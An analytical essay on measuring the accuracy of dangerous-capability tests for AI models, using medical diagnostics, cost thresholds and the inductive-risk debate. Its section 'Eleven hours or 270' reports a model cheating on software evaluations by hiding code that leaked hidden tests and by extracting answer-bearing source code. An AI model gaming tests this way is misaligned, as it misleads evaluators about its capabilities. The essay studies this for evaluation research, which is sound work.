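The evaluators find 90 dangerous models, all of which the screen caught. If they assume that the 820 unflagged models are harmless, they will report a sensitivity of 100%. The 10 dangerous models that the screen missed never reach the reference test, so they don't lower the reported sensitivity. Medical researchers call this verification bias, and even a perfect reference test does not prevent it. The evaluators can trust only the precision, which is 50% because half of the flagged models are dangerous.

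The usual remedy is to run the reference test on a random sample of the unflagged models too, and scale up the result. If the evaluators tested 82 of the 820 and found one dangerous model, they would estimate that the screen missed ten. But if the screen had missed ten, a sample of that size would have about a one-in-three chance of including none of them, so the evaluators would need a larger sample before they could say much about the screen's sensitivity. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found 48 statistical methods that correct for missing reference results without more testing. Many of these assume that whether a case got the reference test depends only on information the researchers have. That assumption fails if staff send some models for further testing on a hunch they never write down.

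### Audits of AI benchmarks

AI developers don't appear to have used the correction formulas or latent class models on tests for dangerous capabilities, but they have used expert panels and selective rechecking to audit benchmarks. A benchmark contains its own reference, which is the answer key or automatic checks used to decide whether the model succeeded.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes one such audit. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from real software projects and uses hidden tests to check whether a model's solution works. When OpenAI assembled the set in 2024, three experts reviewed each problem. OpenAI later had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

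They found serious flaws in about 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the hidden tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that the description hadn't asked for. These flaws count against the model, just as a reference test's errors count against a screen.

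The audit shows that at least 16% of the whole benchmark is flawed, but OpenAI chose which problems to audit by looking at a model's failures. Tests that accept a wrong solution would mostly belong to the 362 problems that o3 solved consistently, so the audit was unlikely to find them. OpenAI also found that all the frontier models it checked could reproduce parts of some problems or their official solutions word for word, and that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. Because the flawed tests lower scores and the memorised answers raise them, it is hard to say whether the best reported score, 80.9%, was too high or too low.

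OpenAI recommended the benchmark SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Of those, researchers working with AI agents judged 200 to be broken, while panels of five engineers judged 249 to be. The engineers assessed each task before looking at the automated analysis, which is a good way to limit its influence.

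Some tests were also too lenient. For 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The agent review put this figure at 4.1%. The other 445 tasks did not get the deeper review, so the total could be higher. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

Even a mathematics benchmark, whose problems have definite answers, can contain many errors. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI reported on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the revised version in June addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

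Of the 50 problems in the hardest tier, Epoch corrected 12 and removed 7. If all 19 had a wrong recorded answer, a model that solved the whole tier would have scored 62%. The maximum possible score may have been higher, since some errors could have been in a problem's wording rather than its answer. But people who saw a low score could not tell how much of the shortfall was due to errors in the benchmark.

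These audits covered hundreds of problems, but there are far fewer frontier models, which limits every method for measuring whether a test correctly identifies dangerous ones. Suppose a reference test with the same error rates as before flags 2 of 20 models. The correction formula gives a true share of about 10%, but the 95% interval runs from 0 to about 38%. If the test flags none, the formula gives −3%. A latent class model with three tests would divide the 20 AI models among eight possible combinations of results, many of which might contain one model or none.

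The 20 models wouldn't be independent cases either, since several might come from the same developer and share training data and safety training. Measurements on last year's models may also not hold for this year's, if newer models are better at finding loopholes or recognising tests. Evaluators can get larger samples by studying tasks or individual answers, as the benchmark audits did. That can show whether a test scores a model's work correctly, but not whether its tasks represent the danger.

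### Eleven hours or 270

Even when evaluators can see exactly what a model did, they may disagree about whether it succeeded. METR (2026) encountered this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes on half of its attempts.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

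| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | n/a |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and they differ only in how METR scored the same attempts. Counting every shortcut as a failure can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the task without cheating. Counting every shortcut as a success gives the model credit for exploiting faults in the test that might not exist elsewhere. Leaving those attempts out removes the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Even the lowest estimate could be too high if the model also cheated in ways that METR didn't notice.

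METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That may be a reasonable judgement, but the test that would normally have mattered most contributed little to it. METR discloses that OpenAI reviewed and approved the post, but says the review did not change any of its conclusions.

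### When the screen overtook the Western blot

HIV testing shows how a good reference test can become a bad one even if the test itself stays the same. For years, laboratories followed up a positive screening test with a Western blot, and often took a negative blot to mean that the screening result was a false positive.

Trusting a negative blot over a positive screen was less risky when both tests found only antibodies that appear fairly late. Newer screens also find an earlier type of antibody, and the newest find p24, a viral protein that appears before any antibodies. A negative blot therefore no longer means the screen was wrong.

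Geren, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *Detection of Acute HIV Infection in Two Evaluations*, measured how often this happened. One of the newest screens gave repeated positive results for 654 of 37,876 people in New York, North Carolina and San Francisco. A follow-up antibody test was negative or inconclusive for 99 of them. The researchers then tested those 99 for the virus's genetic material and found it in 55, while the other 44 were uninfected.

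They also ran the Western blot or a similar traditional test on the 55 infected people. It was negative for 37 and inconclusive for 7. A study that treated everyone without a positive traditional test as uninfected would have counted those 44 correct detections as false alarms, doubling the screen's apparent false alarms from 44 to 88.

Such mistakes are serious because people in the earliest phase of infection account for a disproportionate share of HIV transmission. In a second evaluation, at an emergency department in Phoenix, patients with early infections had a median of about 3.6 million copies of the virus per millilitre of blood, compared with about 27,000 for patients with established infections.

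*Near misdiagnosis of acute HIV-infection with ELISA-Western Blot scheme* (Medina-De la Garza, Castro-Corona and Salinas-Carmona, 2021) describes a man in Mexico whose HIV infection nearly went undiagnosed. Two laboratory screens were positive, but five rapid tests were negative, and so was the Western blot that his doctor ordered to settle the matter. The doctor concluded that he was uninfected. The reference laboratory suspected infection because of his symptoms and recent exposure, so it ran another screen, which was positive. A later test found more than three million copies of the virus per millilitre.

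By then the patient had three positive results and six negative ones. A majority vote would have given the wrong answer, because most of the negative tests could detect only antibodies that he had barely begun to produce. The World Health Organization had already advised countries to stop using the Western blot in HIV testing, but Mexico's guidelines still required it.

The screen can also be wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Sample‐to‐cutoff ratios using Architect HIV Ag/Ab Combo*, studied the same screen at a hospital in Xi'an, where about 1 patient in 1,000 had HIV. Of the 192 positive screens they could resolve, 108 were false alarms. They also warn that patients and doctors in China often mistakenly take a negative Western blot as proof that someone is uninfected.

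The strength of the screening signal also separated false alarms from confirmed infections. All 108 false alarms had signals below 19 times the cut-off, and every confirmed infection had a signal above 30 times. The researchers chose their suggested new cut-off from the same patients they tested it on, so it may work less well elsewhere. Still, evaluators who record only that a model "failed the screen" lose similar information, because a model barely above an indicative threshold deserves less suspicion than one far above it.

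### A fair umpire

Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks (2008), in *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?*, propose a way to decide whether a new test is better than the reference without a perfect test to judge them by. They recommend using a "fair umpire" to settle the cases where the two tests disagree. The umpire can make mistakes, but it must be able to distinguish people with the disease from people without it, and must not favour either test. It can be another test, a known cause of the disease, or a later event, such as how the illness develops or whether the patient responds to treatment.

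Retesting only the cases where two tests disagree resembles discrepant analysis. But discrepant analysis tries to calculate a test's accuracy, which also depends on the cases where the tests agree, and those aren't retested. Evaluators who only have to choose which of the two tests to follow can ignore those cases, because both tests give the same answer.

Geren and colleagues used the genetic test to settle the 99 cases in which the screen and the follow-up antibody test disagreed. According to the genetic test, the screen was right in 55 of these cases and wrong in 44. Doctors could then weigh the 55 infections missed by the follow-up test against the 44 false alarms from the screen without knowing the sensitivity of either test.

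Doctors can also check the screen's result without relying on the genetic test, which might seem to favour the screen because both can detect the virus before antibodies appear. An infected person will eventually produce antibodies, so doctors can repeat the antibody test a few weeks later. If it is now positive, even someone who trusted only antibody tests would have to accept that the screen was right.

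Wang and colleagues resolved disagreements between tests at a Chinese hospital by following people up for as long as six months. In 106 cases the screen was positive and an antibody test was negative, and none of those people turned out to be infected. In the American clinics, more than half of such disagreements turned out to be infections. The American study recruited people at high risk, whereas the hospital screened a population in which HIV was rare.

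An AI developer might find that whenever its benchmark and its trial disagreed about earlier models, the trial was right. If few of those models were close to having the capability, this is weak evidence that the trial would be right about a much stronger one. The developer could trust the trial over the benchmark for years and discover the weakness of that rule only when a model had the capability.

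Medicine has not settled how to replace a reference standard either. In *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests*, White, Langendam and colleagues screened 5,396 studies for guidance, found 13 relevant ones, and concluded in August 2026 that the field needs formal guidance.

Several things could act as an umpire for AI models:

- The answers people received. If a benchmark suggests danger and a trial with novices doesn't, specialists could grade the advice that participants got from the model, without knowing either result. If the advice was wrong, the benchmark probably overstated what the model could contribute. If it was right but participants couldn't use it, both tests may have been correct about different claims.
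- A repaired test. Where a model succeeded by cheating, evaluators could close the loophole and run the task again. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this would help show which of the disputed tasks it could have completed honestly.
- A later test of the same model. A developer could keep an old model and test it again a year later with better prompts and tools. If it then succeeds, the original negative result was wrong. If it fails again, that could still be due to poor elicitation, so this umpire is much better at exposing misses than at confirming that a model is harmless. It would come too late for the original release but could show which test to trust next time.
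- Consequences in use. If a model reports a security flaw in a program, the program's maintainers can check whether the flaw exists. Nobody can responsibly wait for a biological attack to find out whether a model gives useful help, and a year without an attack is weak evidence, because few people try.

When two tests disagree, evaluators can easily choose a biased third test to decide between them without meaning to. A second benchmark by the same question-writers would tend to agree with the first, and another eight-week trial with the same rules would tend to miss whatever the first trial missed. Evaluators should therefore choose the third test before they know which of the other two it will support, and get people who trust different tests to agree on the choice.

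### The experimenter's regress

Sometimes people can't agree on a reference test because they disagree about what a working test would find. The sociologist Harry Collins called this the experimenter's regress. To know whether an instrument works, scientists need to know whether it gives the right result. But if they disagree about what the right result is, they need a working instrument to find out.

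Collins studied the search for gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space. In the late 1960s, the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected them with large aluminium bars. Other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing. Their results counted against Weber only if their detectors worked, and anyone who believed him could take the lack of a signal as evidence that they didn't.

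One way to check an imperfect test is to calibrate it. Physicists could send a known pulse through a detector and see whether it registered. Collins objected that this assumes the artificial pulse is similar enough to the real signal, which a determined critic can dispute. The philosopher Allan Franklin replied that calibration, together with other checks on the analysis, had given physicists good reasons to reject Weber's claim. Franklin seems right about that dispute, since the critics had several independent reasons to doubt Weber's results. But Collins's objection still matters when calibration is nearly the only evidence that a test works.

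When a reference test finds no dangerous capability, people who expected none will often take this as a sign that the test works, while people who expected one will often suspect that the elicitation was inadequate. Evaluators can check the test with a positive control, a model already known to have the capability. If they train a model to have a particular harmless skill and the test finds it, they have shown that the test can detect a deliberately trained skill. A capability that emerged in ordinary training might be harder to detect, if the model's refusals hide it or it takes an unfamiliar form.

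Evaluators can make the control more realistic by including models whose abilities were discovered only after release, when users found better prompts or tools. They could give such a model to a team that doesn't know its history, along with others that seem to lack the ability, and see whether the team's reference test identifies it. If the test missed an ability that ordinary users had already found, even people inclined to trust its negative results would have reason to doubt them. If the test succeeded, a sceptic could still argue that the next model's abilities will be hard to detect in some new way.

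## The costs of stopping too early or too late

A developer with a worrying benchmark and a reassuring trial can stop testing and act, or it can keep testing. If it stops, it may clear a dangerous model or restrict a harmless one. If it keeps testing, a dangerous model may be in use in the meantime, or users may be waiting for a harmless one. Different people pay for each mistake:

| Mistake | Who bears most of the cost |
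|---|---|
| Clearing a dangerous model too soon | The victims of its misuse, many of whom never used it |
| Restricting a harmless model too soon | Legitimate users, who lose its help, and the developer, which loses sales |
| Testing on while a dangerous model is in use | The same victims, for as long as the tests last |
| Testing on while a harmless model is held back | The people waiting to use it, and the developer, which also pays for the tests |

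False alarms are easier to notice than misses. At the launch of its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic blocked almost all questions about biology and passed them to a less capable model, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it knew this would frustrate legitimate users but accepted the many false positives because misuse could be catastrophic. Users of an earlier model, Opus 4.7, complained that its filters blocked ordinary programming and security teaching materials, and SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* counts over 30 such reports on one website in April 2026. Victims of a miss may never find out that a model was involved, so a developer that judges the two errors by the complaints it receives will worry too much about false alarms.

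The harm from an error also depends on how long it goes uncorrected. *Addressing the need for economic modelling* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that studies of medical tests report when and how someone can discover and correct a false result. A biologist whose question is blocked knows immediately, and the developer can loosen the filter. A developer that has wrongly cleared a model may learn of the mistake only after someone misuses the model, and by then it may be too late to withdraw the model.

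### The action threshold

The action threshold is the probability of danger above which a developer should restrict a model. To derive it, let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, C_F the cost of a false alarm (restricting a harmless model) and C_M the cost of a miss (clearing a dangerous one). The expected costs are

restricting: (1 − p) × C_F

clearing: p × C_M

Restricting is cheaper when p × C_M is greater than (1 − p) × C_F, which means when

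p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the threshold probability of disease as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria with cancer. Malaria can kill quickly, so doctors may treat it even when it isn't very probable, but they want to be nearly certain of cancer before they give a patient toxic chemotherapy.

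If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should restrict a model when its probability of being dangerous is above 1/51, or about 2%. If a miss is 4 times as bad, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. The model in the invented example had a 14% probability of being dangerous after a positive screen and a negative reference result, so the developer should restrict it under the first threshold and clear it under the second. Two people who agree about the tests could therefore disagree about the release because they weigh the two errors differently.

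A 14% probability that the model has the dangerous capability justifies restricting it whenever a miss is more than about 6.2 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who puts that ratio at 50 and someone who puts it at 5,000 should therefore both support restricting this model, even though they disagree about the ratio.

Both costs are measured against the right decision. Restricting a dangerous model also deprives legitimate users of its help, so the cost of a miss is the harm that restriction would have prevented, minus what restriction would have cost. Suppose restriction costs $10 million whether or not the model is dangerous, and would prevent $500 million of harm if it is. The threshold is then 10/500, or 2%. If the available safeguards would stop only half of that harm, the threshold rises to 4%. Weak safeguards are therefore a reason to demand more evidence before imposing them, although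 they are also a reason to look for better ones. (All the sums of money here are invented.)

People's intuitive thresholds can be far from the calculated ones. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies of when doctors should treat suspected tuberculosis. Thresholds calculated from the benefits and harms of treatment were mostly a 2–3% probability of disease, but clinicians said they would want 20–50%. This may be because they regret harm from unnecessary treatment more than harm from untreated disease. Including regret and financial cost in the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9% in a study of 28 health workers in Rwanda, but lowered it from 2.9% to 2.0% in a study of 242 in South Asia, so regret doesn't seem to be the whole explanation.

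A similar reluctance could affect AI developers, because restricting a model is a deliberate act with identifiable losers, while the people a miss would harm are unknown. But releasing a model is also deliberate, and some executives might feel more responsible for that. Either way, a developer that writes down how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm can check whether its intuitive threshold is consistent with that ratio. For example, the 1% limit used earlier for the invented developer implies that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

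### What another test is worth

A test is useful only if its result could change a decision, as *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* says of medical tests. How much a developer should spend on a reference test therefore depends on what the developer would do without one.

After the positive screen, the probability of danger is 44%. This is above both thresholds, so without further testing the developer would restrict the model at either cost ratio. A positive reference result would only confirm that decision. The test can help only if a negative result would lead the developer to clear the model, so its value is

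P(negative) × [(1 − q) × C_F − q × C_M]

where q is the probability of danger after a negative result, here 14%. The first term in the brackets is the expected saving from no longer restricting a harmless model, and the second is the expected cost of releasing a dangerous one. If the brackets come out negative, the developer should restrict the model regardless, and the test is worth nothing.

In the imaginary population, the screen flags 2,150 models, of which 1,200 are harmless. The reference test clears 1,176 of the harmless models, but also 190 dangerous ones. If a miss is 4 times as bad as a false alarm, clearing all of these models avoids 1,176 false alarms, but the 190 misses are as bad as 760 false alarms. The net benefit equals 416 avoided false alarms, or about 0.19 per flagged model. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the 190 misses would be as bad as 9,500 false alarms. The developer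 would then keep every flagged model restricted whatever the reference test found, so the test's value is zero.

At 4 to 1, the test is worth running only if its price and the cost of any delay total less than 0.19 times the cost of a false alarm. If a false alarm costs $10 million, the limit is about $1.9 million, which is what the 153-person laboratory trial cost. Developers may also underestimate the price. Xie and colleagues point out that economic studies of medical tests usually rely on list prices, which leave out costs such as new equipment and staff.

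After the positive screen, even a perfect test would be worth just 0.56 times the cost of a false alarm, because its only benefit would be to clear the 56% of flagged models that are harmless. At either cost ratio, the developer should spend no more than that on any further test.

de Rooij and colleagues describe a quick way to check whether a test can change a decision. There is a lower probability below which even a positive result would leave the patient under the action threshold, and an upper one above which even a negative result would leave the patient over it. Testing can help only between the two. To find them, evaluators divide the odds at the action threshold by the likelihood ratio of a positive result and by that of a negative result. For the invented reference test, this gives:

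| Cost of a miss (false alarm = 1) | Restrict above | Reference test can change the decision between | Value after a positive screen | Value after a negative screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 0.6% and 55% | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 2% | 0.05% and 9% | 0 | 0.68 |

The last column assumes that the two tests err independently. At 50 to 1, the reference test is useful only on models that passed the screen. A model that passes still has a 1.8% chance of being dangerous, just under the 2% threshold, so the developer would clear it. A positive reference result would raise that chance to 42% and change the decision. A developer that is very worried about misses should therefore use its reference tests on models that look safe, the opposite of the usual practice. But if the reference test misses every dangerous model that the screen missed, it is useless on those models too.

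*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) examines how much testing the EU can reasonably require of developers. It supports the usual practice of starting with less demanding tests and moving to more demanding ones if the results are inconclusive or worrying. EU law requires measures to be suitable, necessary and balanced. An evaluation is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk, necessary if no less burdensome evaluation is equally effective, and balanced if its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its benefit.

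One example is a set of three cybersecurity evaluations. The cheapest, HonestCyberEval, directs the model to the faulty code, so failure is informative but success is only a weak sign of danger. BountyBench is more realistic but harder to set up, and CyberGym covers the most cases at the highest cost. A regulator might require HonestCyberEval and use the other two only if there were signs of higher risk.

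This sequence works well if the cheap test is so easy that a dangerous model would almost never fail it. In the invented example, 5% of dangerous models fail it, which is too many at 50 to 1. Mougan and colleagues also measure an evaluation's benefit by how much it reveals about the risk, but a test can reveal a lot without changing what anyone does, as the example's reference test does at 50 to 1.

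### What the calculation leaves out

A test that can't change this decision may still improve later ones. If the trial shows that the benchmark overstates what beginners can do, the developer can set a better cut-off for its next five models. In the 4 to 1 case, a trial whose burden equals 0.3 of a false alarm isn't worth running for one model alone, but it would be worth running if it also saved the equivalent of 0.03 of a false alarm on each of the next five.

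Experience with tests may also help developers notice danger sooner. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, describe a mathematical model in which evaluators judge an AI system by the highest level of danger their tests detect. Because tests can miss things, this estimate tends to be too low. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance of detecting that a system has crossed a threshold is

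1 − e^(−r × d)

where r is the tests' sensitivity and d is how far past the threshold the system is. The chance is close to zero for a system that has only just crossed. If it reaches 50% after one generation of progress, it reaches 75% after two. More sensitive tests shorten that lag, but developers have to build them in advance. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing investment between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. They treat danger as a single scale, which is a considerable simplification, since a model might help with hacking and be useless in a laboratory.

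Tests can also persuade people. The developer may be willing to restrict a model when the probability is 44%, but its customers may not accept that, and other companies with similar models may not follow. A positive reference result, which raises the probability to 97%, could change what the customers and other companies decide even though the developer's own decision stays the same. A negative result, which lowers it to 14%, could make a restriction harder to defend even if it was still the right choice.

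Finally, a test may suggest a better restriction. The calculation assumes only two options, but a trial can show which kind of help is dangerous, as Amazon's did for radiological weapons. The developer may then be able to block only that help.

### Restricting a model while testing continues

Suppose the reference test takes three months and the model will be in use for a year before a newer one replaces it. In this illustration, both kinds of cost accumulate evenly over the year, and a miss costs 4 times as much as a false alarm. Before the price of the test, the developer's options after a positive screen are:

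| Choice | Expected cost (false alarm lasting all year = 1) |
|---|---|
| Restrict for the whole year without testing | 0.56 |
| Restrict during the test, then follow its result | 0.41 |
| Leave in use during the test, then follow its result | 0.72 |
| Clear without testing | 1.77 |

If the model stays in use during the test, the test is worth running only if it takes less than about seven weeks, and a three-month test is worse than no test. Restricting the model first removes that deadline. The delay then only shortens the period in which the developer can benefit from a reassuring result, which lowers the value of the test from 0.19 to 0.15.

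The assumption that losses are spread evenly over time matters a lot here. Models go out of date quickly, so suppose half of a harmless model's usefulness comes in its first three months. By the time the reference test is finished, clearing a harmless model recovers only half of its usefulness, while clearing a dangerous one still allows nine months of harm. A result that would have justified clearing the model in January may therefore barely justify it in April, and the value of the test drops below 0.01.

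At a ratio of 50 to 1, the supposedly temporary restriction during testing would stay in place afterward, because no result of this reference test would lead the developer to lift it. To be able to lift it, the developer would need a more sensitive test. With a specificity of 98%, that test would have to catch about 97.5% of dangerous models before a negative result brought the probability that the model is dangerous below 2%.

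Narrow restrictions sacrifice less than broad ones. By limiting Fable 5's help with biology, Anthropic could make the model available to everyone else. If a narrow restriction prevents as much harm while sacrificing only a fifth as much, the threshold falls from 20% to 4%. The developer should then keep the restriction at a probability of 14%, and the reference test has no value for this decision. Effective safeguards that sacrifice little can therefore replace a lot of testing.

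Even a narrow restriction can seriously hinder the people it affects. A biologist who can't use the best available model may take longer to develop a treatment, and a security team may be slower to fix a flaw. The Next Web reports that Anthropic later changed its filters so that they passed about 85% fewer biology-related requests to the weaker model. By the company's own later judgement, most of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. Anthropic may still have been right to impose them if it couldn't yet tell harmless requests from dangerous ones. But a developer under little pressure from biologists could leave such a restriction in place indefinitely, so it should say in advance when it will review the restriction and what result would end it.

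Competition makes waiting less attractive to a developer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that developers in a race undervalue the option to wait because they fear coming second. In the extreme case where disaster is equally likely whoever goes first, waiting protects nobody. That may sometimes be the situation, but a company that wants to release its model has a motive to believe it is. If the rival's model has better safeguards or lacks the capability, that belief is wrong, and the developer's release would add to the danger.

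Delay can also be dangerous if an earlier model is already causing harm. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models pauses in AI development during which researchers learn more about safety while people remain exposed to the most advanced existing model. In its main scenario, a month's pause at the start reduces cumulative hazard by 0.117, but a pause that begins after about 16 months increases it. By then the existing model is dangerous, and little later risk remains for new knowledge to reduce. Moving research computing into safety work makes researchers learn 2.16 times as fast, but delays that turning point by less than a month. These numbers come from one theoretical scenario, and a pause in development is different from a delay in testing. But testing has the same problem when the model is in use, because enough exposure can cause more harm than faster learning prevents.

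### The argument from inductive risk

The action threshold separates the probability that a model is dangerous from the costs of acting on it. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether scientists can keep the two apart. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they can't. Because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, scientists must decide when it is strong enough to accept or reject the hypothesis, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

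Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require value judgements, but concluded that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose a scientist tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor might use the vaccine on children and a vet might use it on pet monkeys. The evidence could be good enough for the monkeys and not for the children, so no single verdict on its safety can suit both. A verdict based on the stricter standard would be wrong for the vet. Jeffrey thought the scientist should instead report the probability that the vaccine is free of live virus and let the doctor and the vet each decide.

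For the invented model, a report of "below the threshold" is of little use to a developer that can monitor every user or to one that plans to publish the weights, but a report of 14% lets each apply its own ratio.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 14% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 14%, and so has still decided that the evidence for a hypothesis is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. But he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his view, and admitted that these difficulties might be fatal. It is hard to see how anyone could report a probability without taking something for granted.

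Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, makes a more practical objection. Scientists make many choices before they have a probability to report, and the consequences of error bear on those choices too. Her main example is a 1978 study by the chemical company Dow, which tested whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in rats. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers three times and reached different tumour counts. The first examination was for the original study, the second was in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and the third was in 1990 for the paper industry, which would bear some of the cost of regulation. In 1990 the seven pathologists couldn't agree on every slide, so they settled the classifications by majority vote. The new count contributed to looser regulation in Maine.

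In a rat study of dioxin, a pathologist who classifies every borderline growth as harmless will produce few false positives but more false negatives, which could expose the public to more dioxin. One who classifies them all as cancer will do the reverse, which could impose unnecessary costs on industry. Hiding which rats received dioxin would normally spread the errors evenly across both groups, but it only partly worked in this case because the higher doses visibly damaged the liver.

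Douglas finds similar choices elsewhere in the research, such as how strict to make the standard of statistical significance. Using more animals can reduce both false alarms and misses, but a two-year study of only 200 rats cost about $3 million. With 50 rats at each dose, the study couldn't detect a one-percentage-point increase in cancer. Scientists therefore had to decide whether seeing no effect at the lowest dose meant that the dose was safe. Countries that assumed a safe dose existed allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that didn't.

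Evaluators of AI models make similar choices when they decide whether to count a success achieved by cheating, how to grade a plan that is missing a step, and when to stop looking for better prompts. Each choice can change the final probability, and people who receive only that number can't reconsider the choices.

A defender of Jeffrey could reply that evaluators should report more, as METR did when it gave three estimates for the model that cheated. The pathologists could likewise have published how many of them thought each growth was cancerous. Reporting more works well for a few important choices, but less well for the hundreds of small ones that evaluators make without noticing, and somebody still has to decide which ones are important enough to report.

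On Douglas's view, the consequences of error can affect how much evidence evaluators demand, but wanting a model to be safe is never evidence that it is. Jeffrey seems right that evaluators should report probabilities where they can, but Douglas also seems right that this won't make their work neutral.

### When the tester also profits

Jeffrey's division of labour assumes that the scientist gives a probability to someone else, who makes the decision. An AI developer often does both, and it doesn't bear the harm from misses and false alarms equally. Suppose a miss harms society 50 times as much as a false alarm. The developer bears all the harm from a false alarm, through lost sales, but only 8% of the harm from a miss, through lawsuits and damage to its reputation. A miss then harms the developer only 4 times as much as a false alarm. If the probability that the model has the dangerous capability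 is 14%, the developer would gain by clearing the model, while society would want it restricted.

The same developer would also consider the reference test worth running if the burden of running it were no worse than 0.19 of a false alarm. But acting on the result would do society more harm than good. Compared with restricting every flagged model, clearing those that passed the reference test would avoid 1,176 false alarms but do as much harm as 9,500, a net loss of about 3.9 false alarms per flagged model. This could happen even if the developer ran the test honestly and calculated everything correctly.

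Developers sometimes lean towards restricting models, since a single scandal could ruin a company. Anthropic knowingly blocked many harmless questions, but it could still sell the model for other uses, so much of the burden fell on biologists. A developer may restrict or clear a model too readily when other people bear the consequences.

Moving the test to an independent laboratory would help with the borderline choices that concern Douglas, especially if the developer couldn't choose the laboratory or stop the test early. It wouldn't correct the cost ratio, because the developer could still apply its own threshold to the laboratory's probability estimate. To correct the ratio, someone who doesn't profit from the release would have to set it, or the developer would have to bear more of the cost of a miss.

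A developer could start by publishing the ratio. Rudner thought objectivity required scientists to be precise about their value judgements, and a developer can do that by stating how probable it thinks it is that the model has the dangerous capability, the highest probability it would accept, and who chose that limit. If it says only that the model is below the threshold, outsiders can't tell whether it found little danger or was willing to accept a lot.

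## How developers have closed the question

AI developers have published little about how much risk they would accept. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The scores measure written commitments, so a careful company with a vague policy would score poorly. But outsiders have little other evidence for predicting when a company will stop testing.

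### What the frameworks require

Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group may clear a model that stays below the indicative thresholds. If a model exceeds one, the group can ask for a deep dive, but OpenAI doesn't specify what that would have to find before the group could clear the model. It describes the decision as a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests were. The group only makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, with oversight from a board committee.

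Anthropic used to have something closer to a rule about doubtful results. The 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model with ordinary protections if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. If the company couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, the model needed stronger protections, known as ASL-3. In May 2025 Anthropic applied these to Claude Opus 4 without establishing that the model had crossed a threshold.

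Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The company now says it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It wants developers to make a strong argument for safety instead, and acknowledges that they may disagree widely about what counts as a good one. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections, so a doubtful result for a new model would change little.

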